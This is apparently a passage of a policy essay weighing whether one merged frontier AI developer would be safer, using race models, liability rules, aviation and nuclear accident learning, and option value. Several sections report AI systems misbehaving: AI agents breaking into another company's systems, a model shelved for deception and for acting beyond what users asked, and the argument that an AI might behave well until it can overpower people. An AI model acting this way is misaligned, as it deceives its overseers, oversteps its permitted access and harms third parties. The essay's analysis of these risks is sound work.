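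A small change to the model overturns the result. Suppose that precautions reduce the lone team's payoff, each further step by more than the last, so that the payoff is s − s². The team now does best at s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster even with no rival. The s² term is invented, and a different one would give a different answer. The model is good evidence that a race adds a reason to take fewer precautions, but not of how careful a developer would be without a race.

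### Restraint among rivals in 2026

A statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies gives a rough indication of how strong race pressure is. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who help set the pace of AI development.

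A few weeks later OpenAI did slow down alone. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out until a week afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills as a second reason for concern. Days earlier, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

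OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

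OpenAI had therefore withheld a product that it expected to be a major improvement, despite heavy competitive pressure. This counts against the idea that rivals in a race must always release whatever they have. But it is one case, and OpenAI had its own reasons to hold back, since customers do not want an assistant that lies to them and the Hugging Face break-in was recent. OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had been launching them at "breakneck speed", as Gangwar (2026) put it in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, with GPT-6 Astra and two others out that same month. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which suggests that outsiders do not hear of every such choice. They certainly cannot count the models that companies released despite similar doubts.

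In the same month Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, but they offered to do much less than that alone. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The slowdown was to depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government, although, as ABC News observed, any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked. Armstrong and colleagues' model would lead one to expect companies to accept inspection unilaterally, because they lose little ground by it, but to want others to slow down with them.

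An agreement to slow down also has legal problems, since some lawyers think it could count as restricting output, which American antitrust law forbids. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, does not expect to need an exemption and pointed to airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety. That precedent supports sharing information about incidents, but it supports a joint slowdown much less, because airlines that share safety data do not agree to fly less. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading companies' plan "a cartel by another name". His objection would apply more strongly to a merger, which would create a monopoly.

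### The rivalry that would remain

A single Western project would end the race among American companies but not the race with China. Chinese cooperation in a general slowdown looks doubtful. TechRadar, in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, reported in September that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with rival governments would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

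In the no-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. If American companies don't much mind losing to one another but the two governments do, a merger could remove the milder rivalries and leave the fiercest, which it might even sharpen. Hatz cites the fate of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

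A merger looks better in the version of the model where everyone knows everyone else's capability. If pooling computing power lengthened the Western lead, the leader could take more precautions without being overtaken. Which effect would be larger depends on how China responded, and the safety records of airlines and utilities contain no information about that.

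## Who bears the loss when something goes wrong

Even without a rival, a developer might take too few precautions, because it would pay for all of them while other people suffered most of the harm from an accident. People who expect a sole developer to be as careful as an airline often assume that an accident would hurt the developer as much as a crash hurts an airline. Whether it would depends on how much of the harm the developer itself would bear.

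### How bearing the loss produces care

Suppose a developer spends x billion dollars on safety. An accident would do H billion dollars of harm, and the developer's internalised share is s. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as spending rises. The developer pays for its precautions and also expects to lose s × H × p(x), so it chooses x to minimise:

x + s × H × p(x), where p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x)

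With no spending, the chance of an accident is 2%. The first billion dollars halves it, and each further billion reduces it by less. The developer stops when another dollar of precautions would save it less than a dollar of its own expected losses, which happens at:

(1 + x)² = 0.02 × s × H

If the right-hand side is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. For an accident that does $800 billion of harm, the results are:

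| Internalised share | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Spending plus everyone's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | 0.5% | $7 billion |
| 1/4 | $1 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1/16 | 0 | 2% | $16 billion |

These numbers are invented, but they show that care depends on s × H, the money the developer itself stands to lose. A developer that bears a sixteenth of an $800 billion accident would lose $50 billion, and it would spend nothing on care. If the accident were sixteen times as large, the same share would be $800 billion, and the developer would spend $3 billion. A tiny share of a vast harm can therefore be enough to make the developer take care, provided that it has that much to lose. A regulator could also require the $3 billion of spending directly, whatever the developer's share.

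### Airlines

Nearly everyone killed in airliner crashes was on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 30,434 deaths aboard commercial jets between 1959 and 2025 and 1,282 outside them, including people in other aircraft. Outsiders made up about 4% of deaths overall, under 3% in passenger flight accidents, and 58% in cargo flight accidents, because cargo flights carry only a few crew.

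Boeing's figures leave out Air India flight 171, which crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, because experts had not yet classified the accident. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) includes it, along with propeller airliners. It counts 453 deaths in airliner accidents in 2025, of which 33 (7%) were people on the ground, compared with just over 1% in the previous five years. Nineteen of them died in Ahmedabad and twelve in Louisville, Kentucky, where a cargo jet lost an engine on takeoff and hit a warehouse.

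An airline's crashes kill its own customers, but its owners bear only a small part of the loss. According to Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, insurance covers most of the direct costs, so the main uninsured risk is that passengers stay away. They found little or no drop in demand after crashes before American deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Crashes did reduce the value of an airline's shares, but by little compared with the total cost to society.

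Moses and Savage report in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that shareholders lost an average of $4.5 million after a crash. If a crash killed 100 people and society valued each life at only $1 million, far less than governments assume today, the deaths alone would cost more than twenty times as much.

Other studies found somewhat larger falls. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, summarises a study by Walker and colleagues of 138 disasters involving American carriers, which found that the airline's shares fell by 2.8% on average within a day of the news. A study described in the magazine Regulation (1987) found that shares fell by 2.4% after crashes caused by pilots and did not react to other crashes. By contrast, *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines*, by Alcaide, Celani and colleagues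 (2022), found that fatal crashes hurt the airline whatever the cause. It covered only eight accidents, four of them fatal, so the older result deserves more weight. That result suggests that investors punished airlines mainly for what they could control.

The fall in an airline's share price after a crash probably understates what the airline loses. Insurers may charge a careless airline more every year, and investors who already expect some crashes will mark the shares down by less when one happens. Even so, the fall is too small to explain by itself why flying is so safe. Pilots also share the risk with their passengers, the regulator can ground an airline, and frightened passengers can switch to another one. Ho and colleagues, cited by Akyildirim and colleagues, found that rivals' shares tend to rise after a crash that kills few people and fall after one that kills many. Customers of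 a sole frontier AI developer would have no rival to switch to, so they could punish it only by giving up frontier AI.

### Reactors and utilities

A reactor accident can harm people who never bought the plant's electricity. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who compensates them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 fact sheet, *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, gives the current limits. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, plus a possible 5% surcharge. In total, more than $16 billion is available.

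If an accident at a two-reactor nuclear plant did $16 billion of damage to its neighbours, an owner with no other reactors would owe only about $330 million, or 2%. Its insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the other 93 US reactors would pay nearly all the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so full payment would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve compensation above the act's liability limit, and the act does not specify where that money would come from.

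Losing the plant costs the owner much more. Davis and Wolfram estimated profits of $120,000 an hour for a typical two-reactor plant, so its owner would lose about $1 billion for every year it could no longer run. If the plant had ten years left and the accident did $100 billion of damage outside the plant, the owner would bear roughly a tenth of the total. Electricity prices have changed since that estimate, so this is only a rough guide. Even so, a reactor operator's losses come mainly from the power it can no longer sell rather than from what it owes its neighbours.

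Actual claims in the United States have been far smaller. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The regulator was more worried about the clean-up, and now requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of insurance to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor.

Utilities fall between airlines and reactors. Contaminated water mostly harms the water company's own customers, as a crash harms an airline's, but water customers cannot switch to another supplier. A power line can start a fire that harms anyone nearby. Pacific Gas and Electric, the Californian utility whose equipment started the Camp Fire, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and put its possible wildfire liabilities at more than $30 billion. It later agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares. The company kept operating throughout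 because millions of people needed its electricity.

### What an AI developer could lose

Many of the people whom AI could harm have no dealings with the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who use AI for scams, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images. They say these harms are well documented but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. So nobody can calculate a figure for AI comparable to Boeing's 4%. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nearly all the victims of such a weapon would have no connection to the developer.

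The developer would also keep its property. A crash destroys the aircraft and a meltdown destroys the reactor, but a model still works after it has helped someone make a weapon. The developer can go on selling it unless a government stops its use or customers leave.

The law could make the developer pay, but only up to the value of the developer's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and the option to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

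In the model above, a developer with assets of $200 billion spends $1 billion on safety whether the accident would do $800 billion of harm or $8 trillion. For the larger accident, spending nearly $12 billion would minimise the total cost to everyone. Removing legal limits on liability would not close this gap. Japanese law sets no ceiling on what a nuclear operator owes, but the owner of Fukushima Daiichi could not pay for the disaster, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

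Shavell found that the form of liability matters too. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a court sets due care at $3 billion, the spending that minimises total cost in the model. A developer with $200 billion could spend the $3 billion and owe nothing, or spend $1 billion and accept a 1% chance of losing everything, which also costs it $3 billion on average. Any developer with more than $200 billion would therefore choose to spend the $3 billion, even though $200 billion would cover only a little over a quarter of the harm.

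This is a substantial advantage, but the court must know what due care is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts do not simply accept an industry's habits. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. This principle would be essential with a sole developer, whose own habits would be the industry's only custom.

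Compulsory insurance could also help, because few firms in this position would buy enough by choice. In Shavell's example, when a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses they could never have paid. Insurers would have a reason to charge careless firms more, but only if they could tell which firms were careless. Shavell doubted that they could judge how well a nuclear utility trains its operators, and judging whether a model is hiding its goals would probably be harder still.

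Shavell (2005) also considered requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets before engaging in a dangerous activity. No company could meet a requirement that covered the harm from the worst AI accidents.

### Liability and insurance in 2026

The European Union dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People who suffer injury, or damage to private property or data, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. Someone harmed by a criminal who misused a well-made model may find it difficult to show a defect.

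In the United States, most claims still depend on ordinary negligence and copyright law, which can be expensive for developers when the victims are easy to identify. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. California's frontier AI law, passed the same year, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

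Insurers have become wary of covering harm from generative AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses that exclude this harm from general business cover.

Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be responsible for what thieves do with a poorly guarded model, just as nuclear operators remain liable when weak security lets someone else cause harm. They also suggest a federal certificate, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, that would cap liability for companies that document their safety work thoroughly. The cap alone would reduce the share of losses the developer bears, so the proposal would improve safety only if the certificate's conditions compelled more care than the lost liability would have. A company could meet documentation requirements without being much safer.

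### Firms that build on the model

Pressure to be careful can also come from businesses that buy access to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training. The provider does not bear the cost of accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

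Competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains is business taken from the others. Suppose there are five firms with fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and that accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm's model has about 53% more safety data behind it than the firms would choose if they acted together. Adding competitors can still reduce safety, because it lowers each firm's profits. Under the same assumptions about similarity and accident costs, each of five firms has about 17% less safety data than each of two firms would.

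The provider may spend too little on safety, because its customers keep part of the value that its safety work creates. It collects a quarter of the data that would maximise everyone's joint profit if it has the same bargaining power as its customers, it charges a flat subscription, its data transfers only moderately well to their tasks, and they also do some safety training of their own.

Tsoy extended the model to several providers and found that they would charge less but spend the same on safety, which gives no reason on safety grounds to prefer one developer or several. Making the provider share the firms' existing liability would not change safety spending either, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. Additional liability could increase safety spending, but it would also reduce the profits that pay for it. These findings concern only ordinary errors, since Tsoy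 leaves out catastrophic risks. The buyers in the model demand safety because accidents cost them money, but a travel agency has no such reason to pay for protection against a pandemic.

### Would a merged developer have more to lose?

A merger could reduce the judgment-proof problem by combining the companies' assets. Suppose four companies each have $100 billion and each could cause a catastrophe costing far more than that. In the model, each spends $0.4 billion on safety and has a 1.4% risk of an accident, so the chance that at least one has an accident is about 5.5%. A merged company with $400 billion would spend $1.8 billion, slightly more than the four together, and have a 0.7% risk.

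This is a real argument for one developer, but it assumes that a single project would be no more dangerous than one of the four and that its owners would lose everything. A government that depended on its only developer might rescue it after an accident, as regulators kept Pacific Gas and Electric running. Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion by charging the owners of 95 reactors, and this shared liability gives each owner a reason to take part in peer review of the others. Under the same rules, a sole developer would have no other owners to share the cost or review its work.

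### Dams, reactors and the developers' own lives

Firms outside AI can also bear only a small share of the losses they cause. In 1963 a landslide sent a wave over the Vajont dam in Italy, killing about 2,000 people in the valley below but leaving the dam standing. A small share doesn't make disaster inevitable, since American reactors have had very few serious accidents even though their operators bear only part of the harm they can do. But inspectors could shut down those reactors, and a shutdown was very expensive for many owners. The reactors' record therefore supports giving someone similar power over an AI developer, rather than trusting the developer to protect outsiders.

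AI developers have a strong reason to avoid human extinction because they would die too, and some people argue that this makes AI different. But developers have much less reason to prevent a cyberattack on another country's hospitals. Their caution also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and people who think the danger is high may be less likely to take the job. Those who stay may accept a risk for wealth, fame or a cure for their own illness, although billions of people who never agreed to it would share that risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race assumes that a team loses as much from a disaster as it gains from success, and the competing teams still take dangerous risks.

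### Governments as owners

A project owned by many governments might have a larger internalised share, because its owners would answer for the people an accident could hurt. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million citizens, a little over 9% of the world's population. If an accident hurt everyone equally and the founders counted all their own citizens' losses, they would spend about $0.2 billion in the model and run a 1.6% risk, which is only a small improvement on spending nothing.

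If losses were proportional to income, the founders would bear about 44% of them. They would then spend $1.7 billion and halve the risk to about 0.8%. Their actual share would depend on the accident. A collapse of financial systems would cost rich countries most, whereas a pandemic might kill more people in poor ones.

But governments do not always count their citizens' losses in full. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl and governed many of the people the explosion harmed. In the United States, the Flood Control Act of 1928 protects the federal government from claims for flood damage, and in 2008 a judge relied on it to dismiss claims over levees that failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina.

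Votes matter as much as membership. The United States, with only about 4% of the world's people, could make most of the project's decisions alone. Measured by population, its share is below the one-sixteenth at which spending in the model falls to zero. Major decisions would need other founders to agree, so more of the potential victims would be counted, but more than seven billion people would still live outside the founding countries. Later members' votes would raise the internalised share only if the project could not proceed without them.

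## Learning from accidents when one accident may be irreversible

A developer that bore the full cost of its accidents would still have to find out which precautions work. Airlines and reactor operators learned much of this from accidents. Investigators work out why an accident happened and publish the cause, a regulator or industry body turns the lesson into a rule, and every firm adopts it. This process works only if the industry and the people around it can carry on after the accident.

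### The loop in aviation

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the pilots for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, too low to clear the high ground ahead. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, blamed both the early descent and the unclear procedures that had let pilots and controllers understand the same words differently. The Federal Aviation Administration rewrote the rule on such clearances and ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with a device that warns pilots when the ground is close.

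Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting scheme for pilots at every airline, so that all of them could learn from one crew's near miss.

Accidents became much rarer over these decades. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces Rose's figures for individual airlines. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, while Delta's rate fell from 10.9 to 1.6. Most of those accidents killed nobody, but passengers' risk of dying also fell. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts that risk worldwide at about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77, 1 in 1.3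 million in 1988–97 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engines, radar and navigation improved over the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from investigating crashes.

Aviation learned many of its safety lessons from accidents that killed people. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation since the Wright brothers. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) pointed out that as accidents become rarer, there is less to learn from them. American airlines, unions and government agencies have therefore worked together since 1997 to study ordinary flights as well. Their analysts look for warning signs, such as planes approaching a runway too fast, before a crash happens. The group agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety.

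Publishing a lesson does not guarantee that every firm will act on it. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde. In 1995 British Airways recommended changing a part called the water deflector, and investigators of the Air France crash of 2000 found that Air France had never made the change. A strip of metal on the runway started that accident, so the change might not have prevented it. But even with only two operators, the same aircraft and close regulators, one airline had not acted on the other's lesson.

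### The loop after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with more inspections, redesigned control rooms and better training. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and tells each of them what has gone wrong at the others. By the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined. Over the next decade the industry's training staff grew eightfold and the number of full control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71.

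David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, tested whether US nuclear plants ran more reliably after the Three Mile Island accident. They followed 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 runs, and recorded how each run ended. Two thirds ended in an unplanned shutdown, usually because equipment failed or an operator made a mistake. For each plant they estimated the hazard, the chance that a reactor still running on a given day will stop unexpectedly. They adjusted it for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the last stoppage, because both affect how soon something breaks.

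Compared with 1976–79, the reactors' average hazard was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. Plants usually improve with age, but more slowly each year. These reactors improved faster as they entered their second decade, which fits the timing of the reforms better than the usual effect of age.

The worst plants improved most. Twelve of the 15 with the highest initial hazard got significantly better, against three of the 15 with the lowest. David and colleagues thought regulators and INPO had probably concentrated on the worst performers. As with the reactors that utilities later sold, though, plants that had been doing badly might have improved anyway. The researchers rejected this explanation because the best plants did not get worse. But a general improvement could have hidden the best plants drifting back towards the average, so this part of their case is weaker than the overall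 fall in hazard.

Their data also show that counting small failures can mislead. Before the accident, Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest hazard of all 47 reactors. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, and years of unusually smooth running had not exposed it.

### Learning from other organisations' failures

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of organisations that launch rockets and satellites, suggests that organisations learn more from failure than from success. The University of Colorado Denver's summary of the study, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), adds that organisations lose what they learned from success more quickly than what they learned from failure.

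In October 2002 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return with seven people on board. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that within months a special commission had gone through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. In an account of its own history, NASA (2013) describes a pendulum in which success encourages engineers and managers to trim safety margins and save money, until a failure makes them careful again. If an organisation has no peers, only its own failures can prompt that renewed care.

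Haunschild and Sullivan's study is more relevant to whose failures matter. It covers 310 American airlines and their 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and scored how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. An airline with one category of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common categories scores about 1.4.

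Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. In one executive's example, a pilot had taken off without removing ice, and mechanics had forgotten to replace engine covers. The two accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that both had happened because people were hurrying to keep flights on time.

The safety records of the very largest airlines improved with the number of accidents they had already had and with the total distance the whole industry had flown, but not with the variety of their own errors. The link with industry distance is consistent with learning from other airlines, but Haunschild and Sullivan note that industry experience is also a proxy for better technology and new rules. Their result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that big, complicated organisations depend heavily on lessons from outside. A sole frontier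 AI developer would be such an organisation, with no other frontier developer to learn from.

If developers merged and the resulting company served all their users, it might see as many faults as the separate companies do now, but in fewer designs and under one management. David and colleagues found that reactors on the same site under the same utility performed much alike in ten cases out of eleven, while similar reactors under different utilities could perform very differently. The reactors that shared a site usually also shared a design and an age, so management is only part of the explanation. Whether management or design matters more, one organisation running one design would leave investigators little variety to learn from.

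A single programme could keep some of that variety. The Aerospace Corporation, which helps manage American military space missions, has collected more than 20,000 launch and satellite anomalies in one database, though they come from rockets and satellites made by many contractors.

### When waiting is worth more than building

Every step of the loop after the accident assumes that the damage is limited. Economists have worked out how the best decision changes when the damage is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a developer could build on now or later, and assumed that building would permanently destroy the landscape. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value, if the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime. Claude Henry reached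 a similar result the same year.

Suppose that a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and that there is a 10% chance it is dangerous. A dangerous technology causes an accident in its first period of use and brings no benefit. If the accident does 20 of damage and the operator can then stop, building now is worth:

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 16

The alternative is to wait one period, find out whether the technology is dangerous, and build only if it is safe. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so building and learning from any accident is better. Now suppose the accident does 200 of damage because the harm continues after the operator switches the technology off.

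| Choice | Accident does 20 of damage | Accident does 200 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 16 | −2 |
| Wait, learn whether it is dangerous, then decide | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 7 | −11 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Building now is the better choice until the damage reaches 90. Above that, waiting is better, provided that it yields useful information. If it yields none and the damage is 200, the best choice is never to build. The option value is the amount that learning adds to the payoff of someone who has waited. It is 2 when the damage is 20, because they could still build without learning anything and get 7. It is 9 when the damage is 200.

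Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, emphasised that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because they can still postpone. The OECD also treats the chance to learn more as necessary for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Research would rarely settle whether a technology is dangerous. If it caught a dangerous technology three times in four and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 4 instead of 9 when the damage is 200. If it caught fewer than 55% of dangerous technologies, waiting would be worth less than nothing, and the best choice would again be not to build. So people who agree that an AI disaster would be irreversible can still disagree about a pause, depending on how much they expect researchers to learn during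 it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, says that without such learning the only option is to press on, unless one is "really worried". In the example, that exception applies once the damage passes 180.

### Slow adoption and speed limits

A society can also adopt a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so a planner who cares about everyone's losses would let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first and add the others as confidence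 in the technology's safety grows.

One model of adopting a risky new technology includes a numerical example that starts with a 20% chance of an eventual disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The model's formula for updating beliefs implies that the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Adoption should be slower in that case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come.

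Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms in their model adopt a new technology too quickly because the firms count only part of the damage it could cause. They suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the riskiest sectors until the danger looks small.

These times depend on guesses and on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover dangers mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that early trials in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. They model how a technology spreads through the economy, but some feared AI accidents could happen while a developer is still training or testing a system.

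Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by doing, in which a firm scales a technology up, with learning by waiting, in which it holds the scale steady. Scaling up too far may be irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. Some problems appear only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that emerges at a large scale after several years. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), treats research itself as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

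One proposal is to cap how far the firm may scale up in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Under a cap, it can still slow down when it privately learns bad news, but optimism or greed cannot take it past the limit. A proof shows that no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case. Among policies with that guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

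The proof does not establish where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models was, in hindsight, premature, because stronger models had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. How much an absence of disasters should reassure us is a separate and difficult question.

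### The dispute over the first attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers cannot learn from accidents the way airlines did. While an AI is too weak to overpower people, they can study it, correct it and survive its failures. Once it is strong enough to overpower them, it must already have safe goals, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Engineers therefore have to develop their methods on weak systems and rely on them for a strong one without having tested them on it. They compare this to launching space probes, which sometimes fail despite long testing on the ground and cannot be brought back for repair.

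Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sharp difference between a system that is too weak to win a conflict and one that could win. If a system's behaviour changed gradually as it grew stronger, failures at one level would warn developers about the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these warnings to be misleading, since a system that could not win a conflict has reason to behave well until it can. More tests on weak systems would not settle whether they are right, because the results may not hold for stronger systems.

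Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also distinguish an AI's abilities from the power people give it, and argue that this power limits the damage it can do. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, through measures such as better cyberdefence, monitoring and many independent safeguards. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

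Resilience helps only if enough survives an accident to make recovery possible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI system could overpower everyone, better cyberdefence would at most delay that outcome. Halting AI development, however, would give up large benefits and the experience needed to make AI safer if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

AI companies have mostly favored learning gradually. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse in between. In 2023 it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. By 2025 it no longer thought of AGI as a single moment, but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

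Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it does little about an accident inside the company. OpenAI was only testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Because the damage was repairable, OpenAI could start again, and its public account gave other developers a chance to learn too. If the damage had been permanent, the week OpenAI took to notice would have been far too long. Developers can still learn something without exposing the public, as when OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception in testing. But they learn little this way about a system skilled enough to avoid detection.

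### What one developer would change

A sole developer could take the pauses that MacAskill wants, but it would learn slowly by waiting alone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 19.6%. A pause would have to include research that reveals dangers faster than waiting does, and the developer would need to know in advance which findings would make it stop.

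A single developer would also make fewer attempts, which is an advantage or a drawback depending on whether accidents are recoverable. Suppose each new design has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault that causes an accident, and that faults in different designs are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then 34% with four developers, each with one new design, and 10% with one developer. If the accident is recoverable, the other three developers can learn from it, as airlines did after the crash in Virginia. If it is irreversible, the extra 24 percentage points are only added danger. The lower figure would do little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody yet knows how to make the first attempt succeed and want all such work to stop.

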